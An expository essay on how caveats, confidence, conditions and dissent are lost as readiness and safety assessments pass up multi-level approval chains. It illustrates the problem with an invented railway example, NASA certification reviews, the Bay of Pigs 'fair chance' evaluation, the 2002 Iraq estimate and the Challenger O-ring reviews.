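# Information loss in multi-level approval of safety and readiness assessments

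## What is a readiness assessment, and what can be lost when it is passed up?

A readiness assessment is a judgement, made before a decision to proceed, of whether a system, force or product is fit and safe to use. Engineers make these judgements before a rocket launch, and military staffs make them before an operation. The people who assess readiness rarely decide whether to proceed. Their report goes to a manager, who accepts it and sends it to a more senior manager, and so on until it reaches someone with the authority to proceed. The report usually gets shorter as it moves up, and sometimes it loses information that the final approver needed.

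In an invented example, a railway company has fitted new brakes to its trains, and a test team of six writes: "Ready, 3 on a scale of 4, provided that trains stay below 100 km/h. We have tested on dry rails only. One of us would wait for the wet-rail trials." The engineering manager accepts this and forwards it as "Ready (3 of 4), speed limit applies, some trials outstanding". The head of safety adds it to a list of twenty systems as "Brakes: ready, minor items open". The operations director turns the list into a slide that describes the brakes only as "ready". The chief executive looks at the slide and opens the line in November, when it rains most days. Nobody lied, and each version is a tolerable summary of the one before it.

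The *grade* is the degree of readiness or safety that the assessment assigns. It was a number here, but it can also be a word, a colour or a category. The "go" or "no go" of a launch poll is a grade with only two values. A *caveat* is a condition, assumption, evidence gap or doubt that limits what the grade supports; the test team attached three. Each stage in the chain, from those who did the work to the final approver, is a *level*. An *endorsement* is one level's formal acceptance of an assessment before forwarding it to the next, so the brake assessment received three endorsements before the final decision. Real organisations require the same steps by policy. For missions on commercial rockets, NASA managers must assess and certify the readiness of the launch vehicle, the payload's support equipment and the launch site through a set series of reviews.

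### Meetings and certificates

Chains of endorsement commonly take one of two forms. One is a series of review meetings, in which a board hears a presentation, reaches a conclusion and passes it to a more senior board. NASA worked this way before the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and it still does. The most senior meeting can be large. Kestenbaum (2006), reporting for the US broadcaster NPR, described a shuttle flight readiness review that hundreds of people attended and at which about 20 senior officials voted "go" or "no go".

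The lower levels of approval are easiest to see in NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022), which covers the private spacecraft that carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The operating company first asserts that its spacecraft is ready. Managers in NASA's program offices check the company's evidence, a program-level board reviews their findings, and an agency-level board does a further review before an associate administrator authorises the crew to fly. Every review ends with a poll in which board members answer for their own areas, though NASA also expects them to comment on others'. The chair considers the answers before deciding.

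The other form is a stack of signed certificates, in which each level signs a statement and passes it up. The signers do not have to meet, and they may be vouching for quite different things. In NASA's plan, which combines the two forms, an office manager attests that the office has completed its tasks. The director of the Johnson Space Center attests, among other things, that the technical authorities (engineering, safety and medical specialists with their own reporting line) have assessed the remaining risk as reasonable. The associate administrator then concludes that the system is "ready to execute the mission, as briefed", so how reliable that conclusion is depends on the briefing. NASA considers the certificate endorsed once everyone has signed it.

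A board member can ask a presenter to clarify a vague point, but someone reading a certificate usually cannot ask whoever wrote it. However, the certificate's wording stays fixed, while people's memories of a meeting change.

### The four things that can disappear

A word or two often conveys the degree of confidence in an assessment. US intelligence agencies, which also send judgements up through several levels, have written rules for this wording. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence, which are often confused in everyday speech. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and the directive defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 per cent. Confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. An engineer might think the new brakes very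 likely to hold in the wet but have little confidence in the estimate because it rests on a dozen runs over dry track, and a single grade from 1 to 4 cannot record both judgements.

The degree of confidence can also be lost when the wording is copied exactly. The National Intelligence University found that the 2007 version of the same directive called for confidence levels without defining them, and that agencies then used the term inconsistently. A reader at another agency could therefore take "high confidence" to mean something different from what the writer meant.

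Conditions are the "provided that" clauses. Some organisations give them a formal status so that they aren't lost. Under the US Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), an order on the department's more hazardous nuclear facilities, reviewers sort the faults they find into two classes. The contractor must resolve a pre-start finding before startup because the facility can't start safely without the correction. A post-start finding concerns longer-term problems, and the approving official may allow startup while it is still open if there is an approved plan to correct it. The condition stays attached to the decision, but the sorting matters a good deal because a fault that reviewers class as post-start no longer has to be fixed before startup.

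At NASA, an office that cannot meet one of its endorsement statements files an "exception", a form that identifies the statement and lists the outstanding work with its risk to the flight. The exception then goes to the next higher review for approval. An office need not file one if a waiver (formal permission to proceed although a stated requirement has not been met) already covers the shortfall. This gap is probably deliberate, but it means that an approver who read only the list of exceptions would not see every unmet requirement.

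Dissent can be lost even when nobody suppresses it. NASA gives a board member three choices: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. If a member formally dissents, the board's chair takes the decision to more senior management, a representative of the dissenter's organisation helps present the agreed facts and the rival positions, and the dissenter may appeal as far as the agency's Administrator. None of this happens when a member disagrees but supports the decision, and in a tally of the poll that member may look the same as one who agrees. The Department of Energy has a simpler arrangement. The review team's final report includes a Minority Opinion section, so the disagreement appears in the same document as the conclusion.

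A verdict of "ready" also doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Two teams can both report "ready", one after a year of trials and the other by analogy with an older model. Organisation theorists call it uncertainty absorption when a level passes on its conclusion instead of the evidence behind it, so that later readers cannot see the doubt. NASA's plan partly remedies this with a database that links each task behind an endorsement to the proof that someone did it and to the place where that proof is stored.

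Two versions of a US intelligence estimate from October 2002 show several of these losses. Analysts wrote a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, and officials produced an unclassified white paper from it. The white paper went to the public rather than up to an approver, but it is rare to have both texts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, which summarised a Senate Intelligence Committee report, officials removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which turned estimates into statements of fact. They also cut the admission that analysts had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, which was the reader's only warning about the evidence for the tonnage estimate that followed. The Air Force had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones, but officials removed a footnote in which its intelligence director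 disagreed that Iraq's drones were probably meant to deliver biological agents.

### When shortening becomes loss

Chief executives and agency heads cannot read the full test record of twenty systems or the file on every valve, so somebody has to shorten the reports they receive. *Condensation* is the shortening of a report for the next reader, and it may or may not remove information needed for the decision. The railway's engineering manager condensed three sentences into one line, but a careful chief executive who saw that line could still have asked which trials were outstanding.

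Information is lost when the approver can no longer recover something that would have changed the decision. A caveat in an annex is not lost if the summary points to the annex. Nor is an unwritten caveat, if the person who knows it is in the room and the approver has some reason to ask. Access alone is not enough, because an approver who can open a database with thousands of entries, but has no hint that one of them matters, is hardly better off than one with no access. By this standard, "minor items open" was already a poor summary of the brake report, because the word "minor" discourages the approver from asking about the items. Once the slide had only "ready" on it, the approver had no reason to ask about them at all.

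Whether a shortened assessment loses information depends on who reads it and what decision it informs. The Iraq white paper was a summary for readers who had the classified estimate, but the public had no access to the estimate and lost what the white paper left out. The missing wet-rail trials might have made no difference if the railway had planned to open the line for a dry summer and close it again in September.

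The test is hard to apply because whether information "would have changed the decision" depends on what someone would have done in circumstances that never arose. After an accident, every dropped caveat looks decisive. It helps to check whether the approver had previously turned back, delayed or demanded more work when given similar information, but often we can establish only that the missing item bore directly on the decision.

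*Distortion* covers any change in a report's meaning on the way up, including losses and additions, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the white paper's sentence on Iraq's ability to deliver biological weapons included the words "potentially against the U.S. homeland", which were not in the corresponding sentence of the classified text.

### What can be mistaken for loss

Sometimes an approver receives the full warning and goes ahead anyway. In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted "no go" on the launch of the shuttle Discovery. They feared that foam from the external fuel tank's ice-frost ramps could break off and wreck the vehicle, as foam had wrecked the shuttle Columbia. Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that both men crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding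 with this mission" on the flight certificate and wrote by hand that they were "no go" because the vehicle might be lost. Both added that they would not appeal, since the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the space station until a rescue flight came.

NASA rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic" in its risk matrix, and Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category. Administrator Michael Griffin thought the rating was too high, wanted the station finished before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, and chose to launch.

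If the foam had destroyed Discovery, an inquiry would have found a disputed decision but no missing information. The evidence for this is unusually good, because the certificate preserves the objection and the objectors confirmed that it had been heard. *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts* reports that O'Connor felt the agency's leaders had heard the concerns, and both objectors publicly called the launch acceptable in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. The printed form had no place for "no go, but proceed", so anyone who only counted signatures would have counted both objectors as in favour.

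A lower level may also have misjudged the risk from the start. The Iraq estimate had this fault too. PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported the Senate committee's finding that conclusions in the October 2002 estimate overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. That fault was there before anyone deleted a caveat. Even a reader with every footnote of the classified version would have read that Iraq probably held at least 100 tons of chemical agents, and searchers found no such weapons. Investigators detect this kind of error by comparing the first assessment with the data behind it, and they detect loss by comparing the first assessment with later versions. A document can have both faults, and repairing the approval chain would fix only the loss.

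Some false statements are deliberate. The Justice Department's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* describes a 19-year fraud at Sapa Profiles, an Oregon aluminium manufacturer. From about 1996, a plant manager led a scheme in which staff changed failing strength-test numbers to passing ones by hand and typed them onto certificates for customers. A laboratory supervisor led a similar scheme on the company's computers until 2015. NASA blamed the company's metal for two failed launches, in 2009 and 2011, that cost more than $700 million. The company disputes this finding. NASA's director for launch services explained that the agency cannot retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them.

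NASA was in a similar position to an approver who has lost a caveat, because it could not recover the real test results from what it had. But the certificates were false when the supplier issued them, rather than losing detail as they were passed up. A customer who passed one on word for word passed on the falsehood. Investigators could identify the fraud from altered records, the company's admissions and a motive, since employees' bonuses depended partly on production. Intent alone does not distinguish fraud from the loss of information during approval. A manager who leaves out a caveat to avoid an argument does so on purpose but may write nothing untrue, and the next level still doesn't receive the caveat.

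Successive versions of a document are the best evidence of what changed and at which level, but much weaker evidence of why. Officials told the Senate committee's staff that they had taken "we" out of the white paper for reasons of style, because the paper was to represent the whole government. A committee aide said that neither the director of central intelligence nor the official who oversaw the estimate knew who had added the words about the U.S. homeland. Testimony can fill such gaps, and it is usually the only way to learn what people said aloud in a meeting. But after a disaster, subordinates have reason to remember that they gave a warning, and superiors have reason to remember that they never heard one. Findings are firmest when there is both a text from each level and an account from the people who wrote and read it. If only the final version survives, a bare "ready" is consistent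 with a lost caveat, an accepted risk, an honest mistake or a lie.

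## What became of the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" in 1961?

In April 1961 about 1,500 Cuban exiles, trained and armed by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs on Cuba's south coast to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion*, 140 exiles died and nearly 1,200 were captured. Ten weeks before the landing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, had told the Secretary of Defense that an earlier version of the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". That phrase is now a common example of an assessment that readers understood differently from its writers. Enough documents survive from the different levels to check whether this misunderstanding occurred.

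### The evaluation of 3 February

The plan at that stage was to land near the town of Trinidad, close to the Escambray Mountains. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, 17 lettered conclusions, supported by annexes of facts and discussion. Near the end, they summed up with a "favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success, "modified by the specific conclusions set forth above".

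The Joint Chiefs called the personnel and plans for logistic support "marginal at best", and inadequate against moderate, determined resistance. They expected the air attacks to succeed if the exiles achieved surprise and the CIA had estimated Castro's air defences correctly. They thought the Cuban Army would eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces arrived. They also admitted that they had judged the troops from "second and third hand reports", and asked for a team of officers to inspect the force and its logistics. Their last conclusion was that the plan had a fair chance despite these shortcomings, and that even a partial failure could contribute to Castro's eventual fall.

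The document's conclusions already omitted some of the detail in its annexes. In the discussion annex, the officers noted that the amphibious troops had received no training in landing from the sea and had none scheduled, which they thought tolerable if nobody opposed the landing. In their conclusions, the Chiefs didn't mention the training and forecast a successful assault "even if lightly opposed". The officers also warned in the annex that the air strikes could fail if the Cubans turned out to have jets. In the conclusions, this warning became a general proviso about the accuracy of the estimates. McNamara had the annexes and could have found all of this there, but someone who read only the conclusions would have had no particular reason to ask about landing practice.

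The Chiefs' conclusions also applied "fair chance" to the whole plan, although the annex had used it for only one of the exiles' three objectives. The exiles were to land, hold a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and set off uprisings, and join the guerrillas if driven out. The officers who wrote the annex thought the force should manage the landing and the retreat to the guerrillas. They gave only the second objective a "fair chance", because it depended on popular support and political work "rather than on purely military factors". Applying the phrase to the whole plan is defensible, since overthrowing Castro required the uprising. But a reader of the conclusions could easily mistake it for a professional military judgement, when it was largely a guess by soldiers about Cuban politics.

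### From McNamara to Kennedy

McNamara received the whole document and, in a handwritten note, allowed the Chiefs to forward it to the CIA. On 8 February the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, met the Chiefs and they agreed on the inspection. President Kennedy heard about the evaluation the same day, but from Richard Bissell, the CIA official driving the invasion.

The National Security Archive's *The Bay of Pigs Invasion/Playa Girón*, a chronology built from declassified papers, summarises the White House record of that meeting. Bissell reported that the Chiefs gave the plan a fair chance of success, meaning that the invaders would survive, hold ground and attract growing support, and that at worst they should be able to fight their way to the mountains. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had written to him that day that Defense and the CIA "now feel quite enthusiastic" about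 the invasion. Neither summary mentions the marginal logistics or the second-hand evidence about the troops. Bissell may have said more than the note-taker wrote down, and McNamara could have added to it, but Kennedy first heard about the independent check on the plan from Bissell, its chief advocate.

Three officers from the Joint Staff, which works for the Chiefs, inspected the exiles' base in Guatemala from 24 to 27 February. According to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Summary of Print Volume X*, the State Department's digest of its published documents, the officers were generally positive about equipment, training and morale, but the logistics specialist found the preparations inadequate. The Joint Staff then acted on this finding by sending a lieutenant colonel to help with the landing logistics.

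More seriously, the inspectors estimated that activity at the bases was so visible that the odds against achieving surprise were about 85 to 15, according to the National Security Archive. The air evaluation added that the attack would fail without surprise. Taken literally, those two statements put the chance of success at no more than 15 per cent. The Chiefs had made surprise a condition of their forecast for the air operations, and their own officers now expected that condition not to be met, yet there is no sign that anyone lowered the grade.

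### A new landing site

On 11 March Kennedy rejected the Trinidad plan as too spectacular. He wanted a quieter landing that could pass for a Cuban operation, which required a beach near an airstrip from which the exiles' bombers could appear to be flying. Within days the CIA offered three alternatives. The Chiefs chose the Bay of Pigs option, known as the Zapata plan, as the best of the three, but added that none was as feasible or as likely to succeed as Trinidad. According to Foreign Relations of the United States, they also noted that the inaccessible site might limit support from the Cuban population.

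McNamara seems to have misunderstood which site the Chiefs preferred. After the defeat, Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor to lead an investigation, and *Memorandum for the Record*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, contains notes from two of its interviews. McNamara told Taylor's group that he had believed both the CIA and the Chiefs preferred Zapata to Trinidad. Plausibly, he had heard that the Chiefs preferred Zapata but not the qualification "of these three." The notes are not verbatim, and he was speaking after the event. But the Chiefs reported to him, so if he remembered accurately, their main reservation about the new site had not reached even the next level up.

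General Earle Wheeler, who directed the Joint Staff, told the group that his officers had considered Zapata for no more than 48 hours. He thought this was long enough because only the landing site had changed. But the original grade had depended heavily on the site. Trinidad was next to mountains where a beaten force could carry on as guerrillas, and the Chiefs' remark that even a partial failure could be useful made most sense with that retreat available. The Bay of Pigs was about 100 miles to the west and surrounded by swamp. Wheeler conceded that nobody had studied in detail whether guerrillas could operate there.

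On 29 March Kennedy asked whether the force could disappear into the countryside if the invasion failed, and Bissell replied that it would have to be withdrawn. McNamara nevertheless told the investigators that Kennedy certainly had an escape to the mountains in mind, and Taylor's group found that belief in the guerrilla option had "greatly influenced" the approval.

Wheeler told the investigators that he had felt Zapata had "less than a fair chance of success". If he or the Chiefs had put that in writing in March, Kennedy could have compared it with the first rating. Instead, the Chiefs called the new plan feasible, and the Taylor group concluded that they had given the impression of approving it despite their reservations. The last assessment to reach Kennedy was a cable of 13 April from Colonel Jack Hawkins, a Marine officer who was helping to prepare the brigade. Hawkins wrote that he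 shared its leaders' confidence and expected the brigade to overthrow Castro, which largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts.

Three days later Kennedy cancelled the air strikes planned for the morning of the landing. McNamara said that neither he nor the Chiefs took part in that decision. Castro's surviving aircraft included T-33 jet trainers, which proved very effective against the exiles' bombers, so the jets in the February annex mattered after all.

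### What did "fair" mean?

The claim that "fair" meant about 30 per cent comes from the journalist Peter Wyden's *Bay of Pigs: The Untold Story* (1979). Wyden's source was Brigadier General David Gray, who had led the small group of officers that drafted the evaluation. Gray put the chances of success at about 30 to 70, but the group used no figures in its report. He told Wyden that the officers had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good".

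Gray was the best witness to what the drafters meant, but his figure appeared in print 18 years after the defeat, and it was one officer's estimate for Trinidad, not the Chiefs' collective estimate for the Bay of Pigs. The figure has also changed in retelling. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Gardner, gives the odds in the writer's mind as 3 to 1 against, or 25 per cent.

Some readers certainly took the Chiefs to be more hopeful than that. Pfeiffer, a CIA historian, wrote in *The Taylor Committee Investigation of the Bay of Pigs* (1984) that the Chiefs' evaluations had "indicated that the chances for success were greater than for failure". He was defending the agency, but he had also read Wyden's book. Kennedy complained afterwards that all the military experts and the CIA had assured him the plan would succeed. The text of the February evaluation does not support his claim, and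 he also left out the opponents he had heard in person, including Senator William Fulbright and the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger.

In a rival account, officials knew the odds were poor and went ahead for other reasons. According to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Editorial Note*, McNamara questioned on 28 January whether such a small force could achieve anything worthwhile. He later told Taylor's group that he had understood the operation to be marginal, with perhaps a four or five in ten chance of uprisings. He had favoured it anyway, partly because bringing the exiles home would look like a refusal to help people fight communism, and partly because he saw no later chance to remove Castro without using Americans. After the failure, he had some reason to say he had always known the operation was risky, but the January record supports him.

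Chester Bowles, the second-ranking official at the State Department, also wrote down odds close to Gray's before the landing. In a memorandum to Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 31 March, he put the chances of success at no better than one in three. Rusk filed the memorandum. He later wrote that he had told Kennedy of Bowles's opposition, so Kennedy may have heard about the dissent but not the odds.

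Others may have expected the United States to rescue the exiles. *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998) supports the historian Piero Gleijeses's argument that CIA leaders tacitly assumed Kennedy would send troops rather than let the brigade be overrun, while the White House assumed the brigade could escape into the countryside. The CIA officer Drain gives this some support in *Memorandum for the record, January 30*, which records the agency's estimate that success was very likely, where success meant only holding on long enough to bring in a provisional government and provide a rationale for overt force, "if desired".

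If that is right, "success" was at least as ambiguous as "fair". The Chiefs had in mind the eventual overthrow of Castro, Bissell described a force that could survive and attract support, and Drain's colleagues needed only a foothold. Kennedy could not have known from a figure of 30 per cent which of these events it referred to. I would not put much weight on the word "fair" as a cause of his decision.

 

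Two losses are better documented. Bissell left out conditions, or at least nobody recorded him mentioning them, and nobody revised the grade when the landing site changed. The CIA's inspector general reached a similar view in October 1961, finding that the agency had failed to keep policymakers "adequately and realistically informed of the conditions considered essential for success" (quoted in Warner).

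### Sherman Kent and the words for odds

The first of the Chiefs' 17 conclusions was that success depended on local support, which therefore needed continuous evaluation until the final decision. The CIA's Board of National Estimates, under Sherman Kent, was suited to that work, but nobody had told it about the invasion. The board reported in January, and again on 10 March, that Castro's hold on Cuba was getting firmer. Six days after the second report, another part of the CIA circulated an estimate that 75 to 80 per cent of militia units would defect once real fighting began. The National Security Archive notes that Bissell used this estimate to argue that the invasion would set off an uprising.

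Kent already knew how badly words could convey odds. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a 1951 estimate in which his board called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members what odds they had had in mind when they agreed on the wording. Their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20 against.

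Kent proposed a table that tied a few expressions to ranges. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. "Probably not" meant 30, give or take about 10, so Gray's private estimate would have gone to McNamara as "the plan will probably not succeed". Some colleagues, whom Kent called poets, thought such a table made estimates look more exact than they were and preferred to choose their words freely. The intelligence agencies eventually adopted a scale. The 2015 directive on analytic standards has seven bands and puts 30 per cent under "unlikely".

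### How far readers differ

Experiments have since measured the spread that Kent came across by accident. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to assign a probability to each of 41 phrases. The average answer for "fair chance" was close to 50 per cent. This suggests that Gray was wrong to expect readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good", although the participants were not officials reading a war plan.

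Professional readers also disagree about what expressions of probability mean. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes a test of 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that differed only in the expression of probability and gave a percentage for each. They largely agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other expressions.

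An official scale helps only if readers have it in front of them. Wintle, Fraser, Wills and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the terms in the US intelligence scale. Some participants saw only the words, some could open the full table in a new window, some could see the range by moving the mouse over the term, and some saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". With words alone, 32 per cent of interpretations matched the official meaning, compared with 66 per cent when the range was in the sentence. The pop-up and the separate table made no substantial difference, which suggests that defining grades in an appendix may do little to help readers.

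Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues (2014) found much the same in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, which sampled readers in 24 countries. Readers took the official terms in climate reports to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended, and adding figures beside the words reduced the error. This tendency could hide a warning as easily as a reassurance, because readers would think an unlikely success more likely than the writer did.

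### Do numbers claim too much?

The usual objection to stating a probability as a number is that it looks like a measurement. Gray's officers had a few days and one briefing on the exile force, and if they had written "30 per cent", a reader might have imagined a calculation behind it. People who defend numbers reply that "fair chance" rests on the same evidence and only makes the judgement harder to see. A writer can give a range and state separately how good the evidence is. The Chiefs disclosed their use of second- and third-hand reports but did not give a range.

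*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the extra precision contains any information. The study took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to the coarser categories that common verbal expressions allow. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions did contain information. However, the tournament's questions were well defined, and the organisers could check the answers. A single judgement about an invasion, made by officers who never learn how their earlier estimates turned out, may not deserve the same trust.

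*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments on how national security professionals respond to numerical probabilities. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to wait for further information, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the weaker estimators. This seems a good reason to train the people who write the numbers, but only a weak one for withholding numbers from decision-makers.

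The Bay of Pigs itself suggests that giving a figure may not be enough. The inspectors put the odds against achieving surprise at 85 to 15, and the operation went ahead.

### The Iraq estimate, line by line

For the Bay of Pigs, much of what passed between levels was spoken, so we depend on notes and memories for it. For Iraqi weapons, we can compare the text of the October 2002 estimate directly with the public white paper, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence did in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The deletions described earlier left some qualifications in place. The forecast that Iraq, if left unchecked, would have a nuclear weapon within the decade lost its opening "We judge that" in the public version but kept the word "probably".

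Dissent could also survive in a form that made it hard to weigh. Most of the agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought they probably were not. The white paper stated that most intelligence specialists held the first view but "some believe" the tubes were for conventional weapons. This was accurate, but a reader could not tell from it that the "some" included the people who knew most about centrifuges. The committee criticised the omission of the dissenting agencies' names for this reason.

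## What did each level of review hear about the Challenger seals?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in its right booster rocket. Engineers had been finding damaged rubber seals in the boosters' joints for more than four years, and NASA had held readiness reviews before each flight. These reviews left charts from several levels for successive launches, unlike the spoken briefings before the Bay of Pigs.

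A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated the accident. Appendix H of its 1986 report, *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, lists the damage from each flight alongside what managers presented at the reviews that followed.

### The route to headquarters

NASA numbered its levels from the top, so an assessment began at Level IV and finished at Level I. At Level IV, the Utah company Morton Thiokol certified in writing that its booster motors were ready. Level III consisted of project managers at NASA's field centres. The booster project manager from November 1982 was Lawrence Mulloy, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Level II was the shuttle program manager in Houston, who at the time of the accident was Arnold Aldrich. The process ended about two weeks before launch with a Level I conference chaired by Jesse Moore, the associate administrator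 for space flight, according to the Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*.

Marshall held several internal briefings before an assessment left the centre. Appendix H lists a motor preboard, a booster board, a board for the shuttle projects office and a board for the whole centre.

The booster presentation had to get shorter at each level, because each more senior meeting covered more of the shuttle. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes how project managers carefully explained new or major problems and ran through the rest like a pilot with a checklist. NASA's rules limited this choice by requiring managers at Level I to discuss problems with any hardware whose failure could cause the loss of the mission or the crew.

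### What the seals had to do

Thiokol sent each motor to Florida by rail in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. At each joint between these segments, called a field joint, a tongue on the rim of one segment fitted into a groove on the next, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. Another pair of rings sealed the joint between the motor case and the nozzle.

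*Casing Joint Design*, a chapter of a House committee's report on the accident, describes how the joint should have sealed at ignition. The burning propellant reached about 5,800°F, so a layer of putty shielded the rubber rings. Rising pressure would push the putty outwards, compressing the air between the putty and the primary ring and forcing that ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the joint.

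In practice the putty often had holes in it, and hot gas came through. The gas sometimes burned away part of a ring (erosion), and sometimes gas and soot got past the primary ring before it sealed (blow-by). Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, thought blow-by was much more alarming, because the ring then had to seal before it burned through. Cold stiffened the rubber, which made it harder for the ring to seal in time. Boisjoly compared the effect to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge".

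The secondary ring was also a weaker backup than it looked. A 1977 test had shown that pressure bent the tongue and groove apart, which could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Marshall's managers eventually accepted this, and in December 1982 they moved the field joint from Criticality 1R (R for "redundant") to Criticality 1, the category for parts that had no backup and could destroy the vehicle if they failed. Such a part needed a waiver to fly. The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* traces this waiver up to Level I, where an official signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch.

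The most serious grade in NASA's system had therefore reached the top unchanged, but the people who received it interpreted it as less serious. Glynn Lunney, who handled the waiver as Level II manager, assumed that both seals would work unless the parts' dimensions happened to combine badly. Mulloy thought much the same. Neither the waiver nor the list of critical items contained that reassurance. Problem reports also kept the old label, 1R, and the Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program* cites one that still had it five weeks after the accident.

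### Fourteen flights with damaged or heated seals

The table covers every flight on which Appendix H records erosion, blow-by or heat effects in the field or nozzle joints, up to but not including Challenger's last flight. Depths are in inches. NASA's mission codes are not in launch order.

| Flight | What engineers found | Highest readiness review to hear of it | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, Nov 1981 | Field primary eroded 0.053 | None until March 1984 | None |
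| STS-6, Apr 1983 | Both nozzle primaries heated | None until March 1984 | None |
| 41-B, Feb 1984 | Field primary eroded 0.040, nozzle primary 0.039 | Level I, March 1984 | "acceptable" |
| 41-C, Apr 1984 | Nozzle primary eroded 0.034, field primary heated | Motor preboard, May 1984 | A technical issue |
| 41-D, Aug 1984 | Field primary eroded 0.028, nozzle primary 0.046; first blow-by | Level I, September 1984 | "allowable" |
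| 51-C, Jan 1985 | Field primaries eroded 0.038 and 0.010; blow-by in four joints; a secondary heated | Level I, February 1985, for the field joints; Mulloy, April 1985, for the nozzle joints | "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" |
| 51-D, Apr 1985 | Nozzle primaries eroded 0.068 and 0.011 | None | None |
| 51-B, Apr 1985 | Nozzle primary eroded 0.171 and its secondary 0.032; other nozzle primary 0.005 | Level I, July 1985 | "closed" |
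| 51-G, Jun 1985 | Nozzle primaries eroded up to 0.023, with blow-by in both joints | None | None |
| 51-F, Jul 1985 | Nozzle primary heated | None; Level I heard that there was no damage | None |
| 51-I, Aug 1985 | Nozzle primary eroded 0.064 | Level I, September 1985 | "within experience base" |
| 61-A, Oct 1985 | Nozzle primary eroded 0.075; blow-by in two field joints | Level I, November 1985 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
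| 61-B, Nov 1985 | Nozzle primaries eroded 0.039 and 0.017; blow-by in one | Shuttle projects board, December 1985 | "within experience base"; then, at Level I, "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C, Jan 1986 | Nozzle primary eroded 0.011, field primary 0.004; blow-by in one nozzle joint | None | At Level I, "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

Level I heard about damage from six of the 14 flights. Timing caused some of the gaps. Engineers could not take a nozzle joint apart until the booster had come back, and by then the next flight's reviews might be over. The booster board for flight 51-B met before 51-D launched, so it could not consider 51-D's damage, and no later review considered that damage either. Engineers discovered the worst damage, on 51-B, on 25 June 1985, eight days after flight 51-G launched.

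Headquarters could know about damage even when a review omitted it. The reviews for STS-3 covered lesser anomalies but left out the erosion on STS-2, which was the deepest in any field joint before Challenger's last flight. Power to Explore records that Marshall had notified headquarters of this damage separately.

The wording became less informative over time. When Mulloy reported 41-B's erosion to Level I in March 1984, he gave figures. Thiokol had calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory at about three times the motor's pressure. The margin was roughly 5 per cent, on a part that nobody had expected to burn, but a reader could see it and question it. Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, responded by ordering a formal review of the seals. NASA classed his order as "Outside the Flight Readiness Review",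 so the next launch did not have to wait for the answer, which Marshall gave in August 1985.

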